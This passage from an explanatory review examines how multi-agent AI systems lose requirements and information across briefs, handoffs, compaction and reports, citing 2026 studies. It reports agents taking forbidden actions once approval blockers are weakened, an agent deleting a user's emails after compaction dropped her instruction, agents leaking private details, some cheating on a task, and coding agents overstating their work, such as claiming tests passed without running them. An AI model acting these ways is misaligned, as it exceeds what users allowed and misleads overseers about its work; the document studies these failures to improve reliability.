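- misreading a source
- failing to connect correct results
- giving an overlong final answer

The researchers counted how many of ten training questions showed each kind of failure, and bad orchestration was among the three most common. They chose questions that all their original systems had failed, so the ten are not a typical sample.

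A coding agent then repeatedly studied the failures and rewrote the system's instructions and software. On 890 other questions, the system's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.9%, compared with 68.7% for the best single agent. Part of the gain may come from extra work, since the improved system's subagents took 250 steps per question instead of 152.

The researchers examined 11 questions whose answers had changed from completely wrong to completely right or the reverse. Nine had improved, six mainly because agents could now download data and process it with code, and three because the orchestrator handled dependent steps in order. The other two got worse because the orchestrator kept ordering more checks. Bad orchestration hardly declined on the training questions, although the new instructions required specific briefs for independent subtasks. The orchestrator still has to work out which subtasks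 are independent. It can do this from the wording of the Toyota question, but in the supplier comparison it can't tell from the request that supplier A's price applies only to its American data centre.

Anthropic's early orchestrators also started too many subagents, sometimes 50 for a simple query. The company added rules to the prompt, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, and two to four subagents for a direct comparison.

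### How many failures start at the top

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran four multi-agent systems with GPT-4o as the orchestrator and classified the failures by hand. On average, they attributed 67.7% of failures to the orchestrator's planning and assignment of work and 32.3% to the subagents' use of tools. The orchestrator's share was highest, at 79.0%, in a system that retrieved documents. Subagents accounted for at most 36.2% of failures, in a web-browsing system.

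Bad briefs did not cause all of that 67.7%. In the document system, for example, the orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports from below. Zhu and colleagues also note that an orchestrator may respond to a subagent's mistake by changing the plan and then lose track of the task. The failure then counts against the orchestrator, even though it began with the subagent's mistake.

Another of their experiments supports this caveat. They measured how uncertain the orchestrator was about which subagent to call next and fitted a curve to the rise and fall of that uncertainty during a task. When they replaced the subagents' results with clean, correct evidence, the size of the initial swings fell from 3.16 to 0.49. Much of the orchestrator's apparent indecision therefore came from the results it received.

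*AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) audited 824 logs and sorted the errors at handoffs into four types. In 36.8% of the errors an agent passed on something wrong, in 29.1% it left out a needed detail, in 27.3% the two agents used a name or reference differently, and in 6.8% the task went to an agent unsuited to it. Cemri and colleagues found a much lower share of withheld information, but theirs is a share of all faults, including those that involve only one agent.

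### Why subagents seldom ask

A person told to "research the semiconductor shortage" could ask which shortage, but many subagents can't ask questions before finishing. In the systems that Gottesman and Stojanovska and their colleagues tested, a subagent returns only a final answer. It could use that answer to ask a question, but that would end its run, and in Stojanovska and colleagues' system the next subagent would start with an empty context.

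A faulty brief can also look sound. The brief about a film called *The Calamity Club* was specific, and the subagent had no information showing that the user had never mentioned a film.

Agents often don't ask for clarification even when they can. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gave five models tasks with missing or contradictory requirements. An agent that asked about a missing requirement received the full original task. In the failures the researchers inspected, agents went ahead without asking. One chose the wrong box without asking for the missing sorting rule. Asking would have taken little effort and was certain to get an answer, so the agents failed to ask for some other reason. They may not have noticed the gap, or training may have taught them to finish a task with whatever they have.

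In ordinary use, an agent that asks a question may have to wait for the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who supervises several agents and is only sometimes available. While it waits, an agent can continue with steps that don't depend on the answer, or search for the answer itself. By the same logic, a subagent should ask early, while it still has other work to do. But an orchestrator that waits for its subagents to finish, as Anthropic's did in 2025, can't answer their questions while they work.

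### Whether asking helps

Most experiments on whether agents ask about incomplete instructions have them ask users rather than orchestrators. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operated computers for simulated users who left some requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5% of cases.

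Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% were not about any requirement. Agents that asked about a missing requirement often still failed to meet it. They met it in 10 of 33 cases on information tasks and 14 of 20 on tasks that required an action. When runs of the same task were compared, four models did better in the runs where they asked a question, and five did worse. *AM-Bench* (2026) also found that agents seldom asked when constraints were unclear, and estimated that asking did little to improve compliance.

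According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks, an agent's question is useful only if it concerns something that affects the result and the person can answer it. Extra questions waste effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant answers.

A subagent may be better placed than these agents, because the orchestrator has the user's request and can answer questions immediately. An answer from the orchestrator would have been enough for the semiconductor brief if the user had made clear which shortage they meant. But the orchestrator couldn't say whether "customer data" includes backups if the employee never specified. The question would then have to go up two levels and the answer come back down, with a chance of distortion at each step.

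Lin and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether questions between agents help. They added a separate module that reads each message at a handoff and decides whether to ask one of the agents a short question. The module first learned from a stronger model's decisions, and further training rewarded it for questions that settled the matter and penalised it for needing another question or asking too often. Across five sets of tasks, it raised accuracy by up to 4.69% and added less than 10% to cost and delay. The gain is modest, and the module was trained specifically to look for gaps. An ordinary subagent allowed to ask questions would still have to notice that its brief was missing something.

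## How requirements lose their force between agents

A brief can mention every requirement and still present one as optional. In the supplier comparison, the brief to the pricing subagent mentioned EU storage, but the word "ideally" turned a rule into a preference. A requirement is binding if it rules out some of the agent's options, and it is only advice if the agent may weigh it against a low price or a deadline.

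Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, use the term "constraint drift" for the loss of a constraint's "operational force" as work moves between agents. In one of their programming examples, a rule against deleting anything outside the login code becomes "clean up irrelevant files" in a summary. In another, permission to inspect a live system's settings becomes permission to edit them after the task is delegated. Each agent may follow the instructions it received even though the original rule no longer governs the action that matters.

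### A missing approval becomes a formality

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind *PerspectiveGap*) reports the most detailed experiment on this kind of loss. In one scenario, a company wants to send a document outside the firm before a deadline, but its security team hasn't approved this. A reviewing agent marks the missing approval as a reason to stop and suggests requesting it as a safe alternative. The handoff to the executor agent still mentions the approval but no longer treats it as a reason to stop, calling it "a formality that will be completed after". The executor acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

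Each of the 1,296 runs had the same three stages. A reviewer with all the information identified a *blocker*, an unmet condition that rules out an action. A model then wrote a handoff under instructions that varied from run to run. Finally, the executor, which could see the handoff and the goal but not the underlying policy, chose from a fixed list of actions. The reviewer always found the blocker and the permissions never changed, so any weakening happened in the handoff.

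A complete blocker had four parts: an instruction to stop, the unmet condition, the role that could resolve it, and a safe alternative. Sun and colleagues counted a blocker as weakened if the handoff presented it as a caveat, postponed it, or left out something the executor needed to respect it. When the handoff carried the blocker forward unchanged, no blocker was weakened and no executor chose a forbidden action. The researchers then had the model transform the handoff in five ways. For transformations with several variants, the table shows the one that weakened the most blockers.

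| Transformation | What happened to the blocker | Blockers weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated compression | Successive summaries shortened it | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Deferred responsibility | The handoff left the approval for someone later to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated reassurance | Several stages described the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Absorption into a plan | A plan or deadline came first, and the blocker became a change to it | 65.3% | 29.2% |
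| Appeal to precedent | A similar past case stood in for current approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |

In one compressed handoff, the summary left out that approval for a support ticket wasn't transferable, so the approval carried over to a copy of the ticket. The compression figure is weaker evidence about long chains of agents than it appears, because a single model wrote the whole simulated chain in one response and no message passed through several agents.

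### Why weakened requirements don't always cause harm

Repeated compression weakened more blockers than deferred responsibility did, but it led to only about half as many forbidden actions. The number of weakened blockers describes the handoff, while the number of forbidden actions also depends on what the executor does with the handoff.

A damaged handoff can still contain enough information for the executor to avoid a forbidden action. Nearly half of the compressed handoffs still named the safe alternative, which may explain why most compressed handoffs did no harm. In a separate test on damaged handoffs, adding only the safe alternative cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 10.9%. Deferred responsibility probably does more damage because it gives the executor a reason to go ahead. In one example, a note in the agents' shared memory looked like authorisation, and no particular agent was responsible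 for getting real approval.

The executor's own instructions also matter. Sun and colleagues told it to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let caveats stop it. Once a handoff had turned a blocker into a caveat, an executor that went ahead was following its instructions. The forbidden-action rates would presumably be lower for agents with standing instructions to check permissions.

Results also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in its reasoning mode weakened 64.8% of blockers, and 58.3% of its runs ended in a forbidden action. GPT-5.4 mini weakened 22.7% of blockers, and none of its runs ended in a forbidden action.

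A lost requirement does no visible harm until an agent has the chance to break it. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Missing Boundary* with five models in simulated office and technical jobs. In some runs, they removed the limits on the agent's authority from its context. They also varied whether a forbidden action was available. When it was available, agents took it in 55% of runs if the limits were missing and 9% if they were intact. When it was unavailable, the rate was zero by definition. A team can therefore lose a rule early in a task and show no sign of it until much later, when an agent is able to delete a database or issue a refund.

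### Repairing the handoff or only the decision

Sun and colleagues tested repairs on 64 handoffs, nearly all with weakened blockers, giving each to two executors. Without repair, the executors recognised the blocker 6.2% of the time and chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring all four parts raised recognition to 99.2% and reduced forbidden actions to zero.

In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the instruction to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero. Telling the executor which condition was unmet, without saying that this ruled out the action, reduced them only to 73.4%.

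The researchers also tried leaving the 64 handoffs alone and changing the executor's instructions. A mild prompt to check for visible authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and a stricter one cut them to zero. But 95.3% of the handoffs still contained a weakened blocker. Someone who looked only at the final actions would conclude that the system worked, but the next agent to use the same handoff, perhaps for planning or an audit, might not have the extra prompt. In the supplier comparison, a final check could reject supplier C for storing data in the United States, but if "ideally with EU storage" stays in the brief, an agent that reuses it can recommend C again.

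Li and colleagues found a similar gap between outcome and process when they replayed 4,979 records of agent teams handling private information in healthcare, finance, law and business. Filtering the final answers reduced the share that leaked forbidden information from 27.2% to 2.9%. But in 68.8% of the records, agents had already passed such information to each other through internal messages or shared memory, which the filter did not prevent.

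Sun and colleagues' percentages describe what happens after a handoff has gone wrong, not how often ordinary agents weaken a requirement. The researchers imposed the transformations, and the tasks were synthetic, with clear rules and a short list of possible actions. Measuring how often handoffs go wrong would require agents that write them without that intervention.

### When agents write their own handoffs

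In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) had agents do a bank's customer checks, such as sanctions screening. A single agent, a chain of three agents, or an orchestrator with subagents handled each case. The agents had the full text of the bank's policy, and nobody told them to shorten or play down anything. A subagent knew that its report was all the orchestrator would receive.

The researchers looked at facts that triggered or removed a duty under the policy and had to cross two handoffs to reach the deciding agent. With Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small model, the chain lost 9 of the 16 such facts it discovered (56%), and the orchestrator and subagents lost 22 of 26 (85%). With GPT-4.1 mini, the chain lost 1 of 30, and the orchestrator and subagents lost 1 of 18. The single agent lost none because it had no handoffs.

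In these cases the policy stayed intact but the fact that should have triggered it was lost, which has the same effect as losing the policy. In one task, a subagent discovered that a company had a hidden owner. When its report left this out, the orchestrator never screened the owner. In another, a customer had the same name as a politically exposed person (someone whose public position calls for extra checks), but their dates of birth and nationalities showed that they were different people. When the report omitted the mismatch, the orchestrator escalated the innocent customer's case. Making the orchestrator more cautious would therefore fix the first error but make the second more common.

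The orchestrator and subagents found relevant facts in 27 of 100 cases, compared with 16 for the single agent. But those facts survived the handoffs in only 5 cases, so the single agent had relevant facts to act on in about three times as many cases.

These rates are rough because the counts are small and the software searched for particular terms, so it could count a paraphrase as a loss. The agents also performed badly overall, with only 8 of 596 runs meeting every condition for success. Both models are old, and the large gap between them suggests that a current model would lose fewer facts. Li and Wang say they haven't ruled out that better handoff instructions would solve the problem.

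### Facts survive better than the rules about them

An agent can leave a restriction out of a handoff even when it passes on every useful fact. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in which one agent summarises a conversation for another. Each conversation contained facts the next agent needed, private details it didn't need, and phrases limiting the use of those details, such as "for the coordinator only".

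The researchers scored each item from 0 if it was absent to 1 if it was fully preserved. With ordinary summaries, three models averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 for the limiting phrases and at least 0.98 for the useful facts. When the researchers limited summaries to 25 words, the averages for the phrases fell to between 0.56 and 0.69, while those for the facts stayed above 0.97. Between 25% and 39% of the phrases were missing entirely, but none of the facts were. The word limit was severe, so the ordinary summaries are a better guide to everyday losses, but the test does show that the models dropped limiting phrases before useful facts when space was short.

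Even when a restriction survives, its wording strongly affects whether the next agent follows it. In a further test, the handoff contained a private detail, and the researchers varied only the warning attached to it. GPT-5-mini revealed the detail in all 48 cases without a warning, 44 with "use discretion", 10 with "please consider not disclosing", and 2 with "do not disclose". Two other models followed the same pattern. The polite request worked fairly well because it named the action to avoid. "Use discretion" showed that the matter was sensitive but left the agent to decide what to do about it, much as a handoff that mentions a missing approval leaves the executor to decide whether it matters.

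When agents could recall only part of the earlier record, the score for limiting phrases fell over three handoffs by 0.38 with GPT-5-mini and 0.28 with DeepSeek-R1-32B. Leaks to the final audience sometimes became rarer because the later summaries had also lost the private detail, so the outcome could look better even as the record got worse, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

Such leaks also happen without delegation. A single GPT-5-mini agent that could see the original conversation, including its limiting phrases, still revealed the private detail in 20 of 48 cases. After a handoff with an explicit restriction, it did so in only 2 of 48, so a well-written handoff can make a rule clearer than it was in the original conversation.

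### How compaction drops standing instructions

An agent also hands work to itself when compaction replaces its record with a summary. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction", and the agent began deleting emails. She wasn't certain this was the full explanation, since the agent might also have had a leftover instruction to be proactive.

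Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation 100 times with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but in 30 sessions the agent deleted emails afterwards without approval. The summary kept the instruction to wait in only 25 sessions. Agents deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%).

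When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, agents still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session, the summary had dropped the instruction and described the task as deleting promotional emails. Restating a rule may therefore not be enough if the rest of the record contradicts it.

The researchers then inserted instructions into long records of chats, tool use and web research, and tested several ways of compacting the records. On average, 17% of the instructions survived, but GPT-5.4 mini kept from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the type of record. No method kept more than 28.6% of 126 requirements that software users had written in reports of bugs and other issues. Direct and emphatic wording helped somewhat, and keeping a separate list of constraints outside the summary preserved over 90% of them.

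Evidence from real programming sessions is more encouraging. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 sessions with Claude Code and found that 81% of the users' 269 requirements survived the next compaction. But while the summaries dropped only 6.2% of requirements about what to build, they dropped 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers' explanation is that an agent can work out what it is building from the files it has already written, whereas a rule such as "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation.

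Losses also build up over successive summaries. In another of their tests, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no work derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a rule that was dropped could not be recovered. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The lost rules didn't explain why some agents started cheating, because the cheating began before the first summary.

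Compaction can also change the status of the information it keeps. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) used tasks that an agent had already solved without compaction. With the best summarising model, agents solved only 68.5% of these tasks. In some failures, the summary had reopened an option the agent had already ruled out. In a hierarchy, supplier C could return to the shortlist in this way without anyone deciding to relax the EU rule.

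The ban on contacting suppliers is even easier to lose. The comparison table will show where each supplier stores its data, but it has no column for what the agents must not do. If the orchestrator's record is compacted between two rounds of briefs and the summary omits the ban, the second round of subagents won't receive it.

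## What summaries leave out on the way up

A subagent's report is far shorter than the work it describes. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared coding agents' final messages with logs of their actions in 5,851 real sessions. The median session contained 59 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the session's actions.

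Getting a short report is a large part of the reason to delegate, so brevity isn't a fault in itself. But reports were almost equally sparse whether or not a developer later had to correct the code, so a reader can't treat a sparse report as a warning sign.

### What a report needs besides its conclusion

The orchestrator needs evidence for each claim it will rely on. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same public collection of sessions. Of these, 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved.

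Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. The tests were evidence that the code worked, but not that the agent had delivered it. In other sessions, there was no evidence behind the claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found an agent that reported "all tests pass" after searching through the test files without ever running them.

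A report also needs to convey the sender's doubts. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that an agent that barely prefers an answer can send exactly the same message as one that is certain of it. In their tests, every receiving model was less overconfident when the handoff included a signal of the sender's uncertainty.

Doubts can also disappear between one message and the next. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, a program played no sound, and a delegated assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio. The final report stated as fact that this component produced a silent stream, although no test had isolated it as the cause. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) reports that software that turns conversations into stored memories similarly rewrites tentative remarks as facts, and that agents then act on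 statements they would have discounted in the original wording.

Knowing which attempts failed saves the next agent from repeating them, but the finished work may show no trace of them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned 28% of the steps in their stated plans. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more the order of events in its report resembled the plan rather than what it had done. The comparison is coarse because it sorts all actions into six types and a typical report has only four claims. Still, it suggests that an orchestrator may read a report that follows the plan without learning that the plan failed.

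The hardest facts to report are those whose importance only the orchestrator can see. In the supplier comparison, neither the pricing subagent nor the storage subagent had a reason to connect supplier A's advertised price with its American data centre. Telling each subagent to "report everything important" wouldn't help much, because each one judges importance by its own subtask.

### Taking over unfinished work

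In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much working without such information hinders an agent. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems, and had another agent take over. The second agent always received the original task and the code as the first had left it. It also received either nothing more, the full log of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, or a structured note. The note had fixed fields for the files changed, the latest test result, failures, remaining uncertainty, changes that might need undoing, and a recommended next step.

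The table shows the median number of events (the successor's actions and their results), with the share of tasks solved in brackets.

| Successor | Code only | Full log | Free summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99 (46%) | 41 (52%) | 53 (51%) | 55 (51%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49 (43%) | 21 (49%) | 33 (44%) | 39 (44%) |
| Devstral Small 2 | 175 (34%) | 73 (49%) | 123 (44%) | 125 (45%) |

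Every kind of record reduced work, cutting the number of events by 20% to 59%. The effect on success was smaller, and for the two kinds of notes it was statistically significant only with Devstral. A successor can often rediscover what its predecessor found, but it has to repeat tests and reread files. An evaluation that counts only solved tasks will therefore miss most of the harm from a poor handoff.

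Missing information did the most harm after a failed test. At 31 of the interruptions, the first agent had just changed the code in response to a failure. Devstral solved 19% of these tasks with the code alone, and 39% with either the full log or the free summary. The code showed the first agent's change, but not the reason for it or which test had failed.

No format was best in every case. In one task, only the successor with the full log succeeded. In another, only the successor with the structured note did, because the note recorded the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial fix. In a third, the structured note left it unclear whether the code had passed its tests, and the successor that received it failed, while those with the log or the free summary succeeded. A structured note may leave out details its designer didn't think to ask for. The full log avoids that problem,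 but it made the successor's first prompt about nine times as long as the notes did.

These successors could at least inspect the code, whereas an orchestrator often has only the report.

### Copying stated facts through six hops

Facts that a report does state can survive a long chain of agents. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, wrote briefs containing twelve invented facts, such as a deadline, a budget, the person responsible and a forbidden action. Each of six agents in turn received only the previous message and had to restate the complete brief. A strong model then answered twelve questions from each message, and software compared its answers with the original facts.

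Zeng tried five message formats: free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, JSON (a structured data format, here with six fixed headings), subject–relation–object lists, and lists of labelled values. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six hops in every format. Most of the loss occurred when the first agent converted the brief into the format. Prose with the instruction to be exact lost nothing, and its messages were about a quarter shorter than the JSON ones.

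When each agent also had to decide which item was most urgent, it wrote 24% to 53% more, but accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. Ao and colleagues' relay did collapse, but its first agent had to analyse a question without answering it, while Zeng's agents only had to copy what they passed on. The number of hops therefore can't explain that collapse by itself.

A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, kept only 61% to 82% of the facts after six hops, depending on the format. With exact prose, it kept 96% after the first hop and 82% after the sixth. With JSON, it lost a fifth of the facts on the first hop but only another 5 percentage points over the next five. Zeng suggests that fixed headings give each fact a stable place, though other properties of JSON could explain the slower loss. At these rates, JSON would overtake exact prose only after nine or ten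 hops, far more than a hierarchy with two or three levels needs.

Zeng also replaced the name of a person responsible for a task with a wrong one in the weak model's messages after the third hop. The wrong name was still there after the sixth hop in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. Correct names survived about as often in unaltered copies of the same chains, so a chain that copies details reliably will also pass on false ones. The error had no detectable effect on the other eleven facts. The agents had no way to notice the mistake because nothing else in the brief implied the right name.

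### Handing on rules that nobody has stated

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) studied a harder kind of handoff, in which the agents first had to work out what to pass on. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one of them, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials by whether they are off, dim, bright or blinking. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one other move in between. If the agent doesn't finish within three moves, the attempt ends.

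The agent knows neither these rules nor the goal. Each attempt, which Liu calls a life, earns a score from 0 to 5 for progress towards the goal. The rules stay the same in every life, but the starting situation changes, so the next player can't succeed by repeating an earlier sequence of moves. Each world's rules fit in a note of at most 300 characters. Agents given such a note averaged at least 4.6 out of 5, so they could follow the rules once they knew them.

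Liu compared six conditions. Solo and Oracle consist of single lives, and the other four are sequences of eight lives.

| Condition | What the player knows about earlier lives | What the writer of the next note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | No note |
| Relay | A 300-character note | That note and the writer's own life |
| Compaction relay | A 300-character note | That note and the full record of every life so far |
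| Record relay | The full record | No note |
| Memory | Everything, because one agent plays all eight lives | No note |
| Oracle | Nothing, but the player receives the designer's note with all the rules | No note |

Solo sets the bottom of the scale and Oracle sets the top. Relay is the ordinary handoff, a design borrowed from an experiment with chains of human players. The remaining conditions change one thing at a time. Memory and Record relay differ only in whether the same agent continues. In Record relay the next player gets the record, while in Compaction relay it gets a short note. Relay uses notes of the same length as Compaction relay, but each note after the first is a summary of a summary.

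All six models learned less as a chain of agents (Relay) than as a single agent with access to its own history (Memory). Over the last four lives, the chain lost between 19% (GPT-6 Astra) and 48% (GPT-5.6 Luna) of what the single agent gained from its history. The eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent in its fourth life for four of the models, and in its second or third life for the other two.

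### Why summarising summaries costs most

To find the cause, Liu ran all four sequences on the ten worlds where each of three models had lost the most. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 4.24 with Memory, 4.29 with Record relay, 3.47 with Compaction relay and 1.65 with Relay. Its total loss of 2.59 points therefore splits into three parts:

2.59 = −0.05 (changing the agent) + 0.82 (compressing once) + 1.82 (compressing repeatedly).

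A new agent with the full record did as well as the original agent. Condensing the full record into 300 characters lowered performance, and building each note on the previous one caused a further loss more than twice as large. Letting the writers read the full record recovered 70% of the combined loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, without making the notes any longer. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, recovered only 40%, and it lost slightly more from condensing the record than from building notes on earlier notes.

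The two high figures probably overstate the usual benefit. Liu chose these worlds because the chains had done especially badly in them, and some of those results will have been bad luck that a second experiment would not repeat. Across all 56 worlds, access to the full record still recovered 61% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss.

The chain of notes usually preserved correct conclusions but often failed to reach them. A fact that GPT-6.1 Sol stated correctly in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. On 12 worlds, including the ten with the largest losses, ordinary notes late in the chain had 24% of the rules correct, compared with 47% for notes written from the full record.

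Suppose one agent sees a dim lamp next to one dial setting, and its successor sees a bright lamp next to another. Either observation alone looks like a detail specific to that agent's life, but an agent that has both can work out that the lamp shows how to set the dial. If the first agent leaves its observation out of the note it passes on, neither its successor nor any later agent can make the comparison.

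More detailed instructions didn't solve this. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 with the plain request, 1.98 when Liu told it to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when it had to list what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open. Allowing a longer note of 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because the agents had room to pass on observations they couldn't yet explain. Increasing the length to 3,000 characters brought no further gain.

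### How copying can succeed where learning is lost

Differences between models can't explain why Zeng found almost no loss and Liu found so much. Zeng's strong model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was almost perfect at its task. Liu tested nearly the same model, its successor V4.1 Flash, on a different task, and it lost 39% of what it could have learned.

In Zeng's experiment, the first message listed all the facts, and every agent was told to preserve them. Liu's agents had no such list and had to decide which observations mattered before they understood the world, with little space to report them. They still preserved most facts once an agent had stated them correctly, which agrees with Zeng's result. Zeng limits that result to chains that copy content without transforming it.

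In a hierarchy, then, a price or a contract date can pass safely through several levels if a subagent reports it and the agents above know to keep it. Findings that a subagent only half understands are at much greater risk. A subagent that writes its report from its full record compresses the information once. In a three-level system, a middle agent then summarises those reports without seeing the records behind them, and this kind of step did the most damage in Liu's experiment. The estimate by He that each level loses nearly half of all findings does not distinguish between these cases.

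Each agent in Liu's chains inherited one note, whereas a middle agent in a hierarchy reads several reports at once and may notice a pattern across them. To make this possible, the subagents must have included the relevant observations. In the supplier comparison, the middle agent could connect supplier A's price with the location of its data centre only if both appeared in the reports.

Each model lost most on tasks it could only just learn, so using a stronger model doesn't simply remove the problem. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing (0.03 points) on the 13 worlds that a single agent with its full history solved within two lives, but 1.01 points on the 23 worlds that such an agent solved only after more than four lives or never solved. The weaker models' largest losses came on worlds that the best models found easy. They lost less on the hardest worlds because they had learned little there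 to pass on.

On a fixed set of tasks, a better model still helps, and the two strongest models lost the smallest shares of what they had learned. But people tend to give better models harder work, which would move the losses to harder tasks, where the user is also less likely to notice that something is missing.

### When an assessment makes different cases look alike

Agents in the middle of a chain often do more than shorten what they receive. They may turn it into an assessment, which can blur distinctions even if it is well written. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (Fernandez, 2026) tested this with a chain of three agents. A Collector wrote a neutral report on a political claim, an Evaluator wrote a critical assessment of it, and a Decider rated the claim's truth from the assessment alone.

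The 50 claims were split evenly among five ratings, from "pants-fire" (a blatant falsehood) to "mostly-true". With GPT-4.1 mini, 90% of the verdicts were "half-true" or "barely-true", and none was "mostly-true" or "true". The pattern was the same with 500 claims. A single agent spread its verdicts more widely.

To find where the distinctions faded, Fernandez converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each stage of the chain, Fernandez averaged the embeddings of all claims with the same true rating and measured the distance between these averages. The Collector left the distance almost unchanged, but the Evaluator reduced it by 10.3%. With the same instructions, the reduction was 28.2% for film reviews sorted by sentiment and 9.1% for invented emergency patients sorted by urgency. An earlier version of the paper reported a 41.7% reduction for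 the political claims, but Fernandez had used Italian prompts with English texts and corrected the figure after rerunning the experiment.

The type of rewriting affected the distance more than the extra agent did. Passing the Collector's text on unchanged preserved the distance. Asking for a balanced account of the arguments for and against each claim reduced it by 28%, more than asking for criticism did. Fernandez attributes this to the similar phrases that balanced assessments tend to use, whatever the claim.

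An Evaluator that looked for reasons to believe each claim increased the distance by 45%, but it also pushed the verdicts towards "mostly-true" and "true", so a greater distance doesn't guarantee better decisions. The distance measure also can't separate meaning from style or length, and many of the tests used only 50 examples. The clustering of verdicts in the middle of the scale is easier to interpret than the distance percentages.

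A middle agent would hide the difference between two suppliers in the same way if it described both as "likely to offer EU storage, with some caveats" when one had a contractual guarantee and the other had only a marketing page. Fernandez recommends asking the Evaluator for the evidence on each side, the missing context and the criterion that separates neighbouring ratings. Here, the criterion would be whether the supplier's contract guarantees storage in the EU.

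## Whether later agents catch errors or build on them

A later agent may catch an error in a brief or report before it reaches the final answer. The calculation in which 20 steps at 90% accuracy succeed only 12% of the time excludes this possibility, because it assumes that one wrong step ruins the result.

A simple model shows how much correction matters. Suppose each agent in a chain spoils a sound message with probability *e* and repairs a faulty one with probability *c*. If a share *x* of messages is faulty before a hop, the share afterwards is

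*x*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *x*)*e*.

If *e* is 5% and no agent repairs errors, 64% of messages are faulty after 20 hops. If each agent repairs half of the faulty messages it receives (*c* = 50%), the share levels off at *e*/(*e* + *c*), or about 9%. Experiments from 2026 suggest that these probabilities depend on whether an agent can work out the answer itself, what evidence it sees, how much it trusts the message, and whether it shares the sender's blind spots.

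### Showing later agents the original problem

In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how often later agents recovered from a planted error. Four agents worked through a maths problem in sequence. The first extracted the facts, the second set up the calculation, the third computed the result and the fourth formatted the answer. Each agent after the first saw only the previous agent's message. The researchers inserted a false step and a wrong answer into the first message, then repeated the test while also showing the original problem to one, two or all three of the later agents.

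The table shows the share of 120 word problems that each arrangement solved. In the last column, all the later agents could see the problem.

| Model | One direct call | Four agents, no planted error | Four agents, planted error | Planted error, problem visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 57% | 21% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 69% | 20% | 58% |
| Phi-4 | 78% | 83% | 19% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 20% | 13% | 37% |

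Showing agents the problem roughly tripled their accuracy after the planted error. Most of the gain came from showing it to the agent immediately after the error, which raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 21% to 53% and added about 60 tokens per problem. The gain disappeared when the researchers replaced every word of the problem with a blank, so the agents needed the content and not just a longer prompt.

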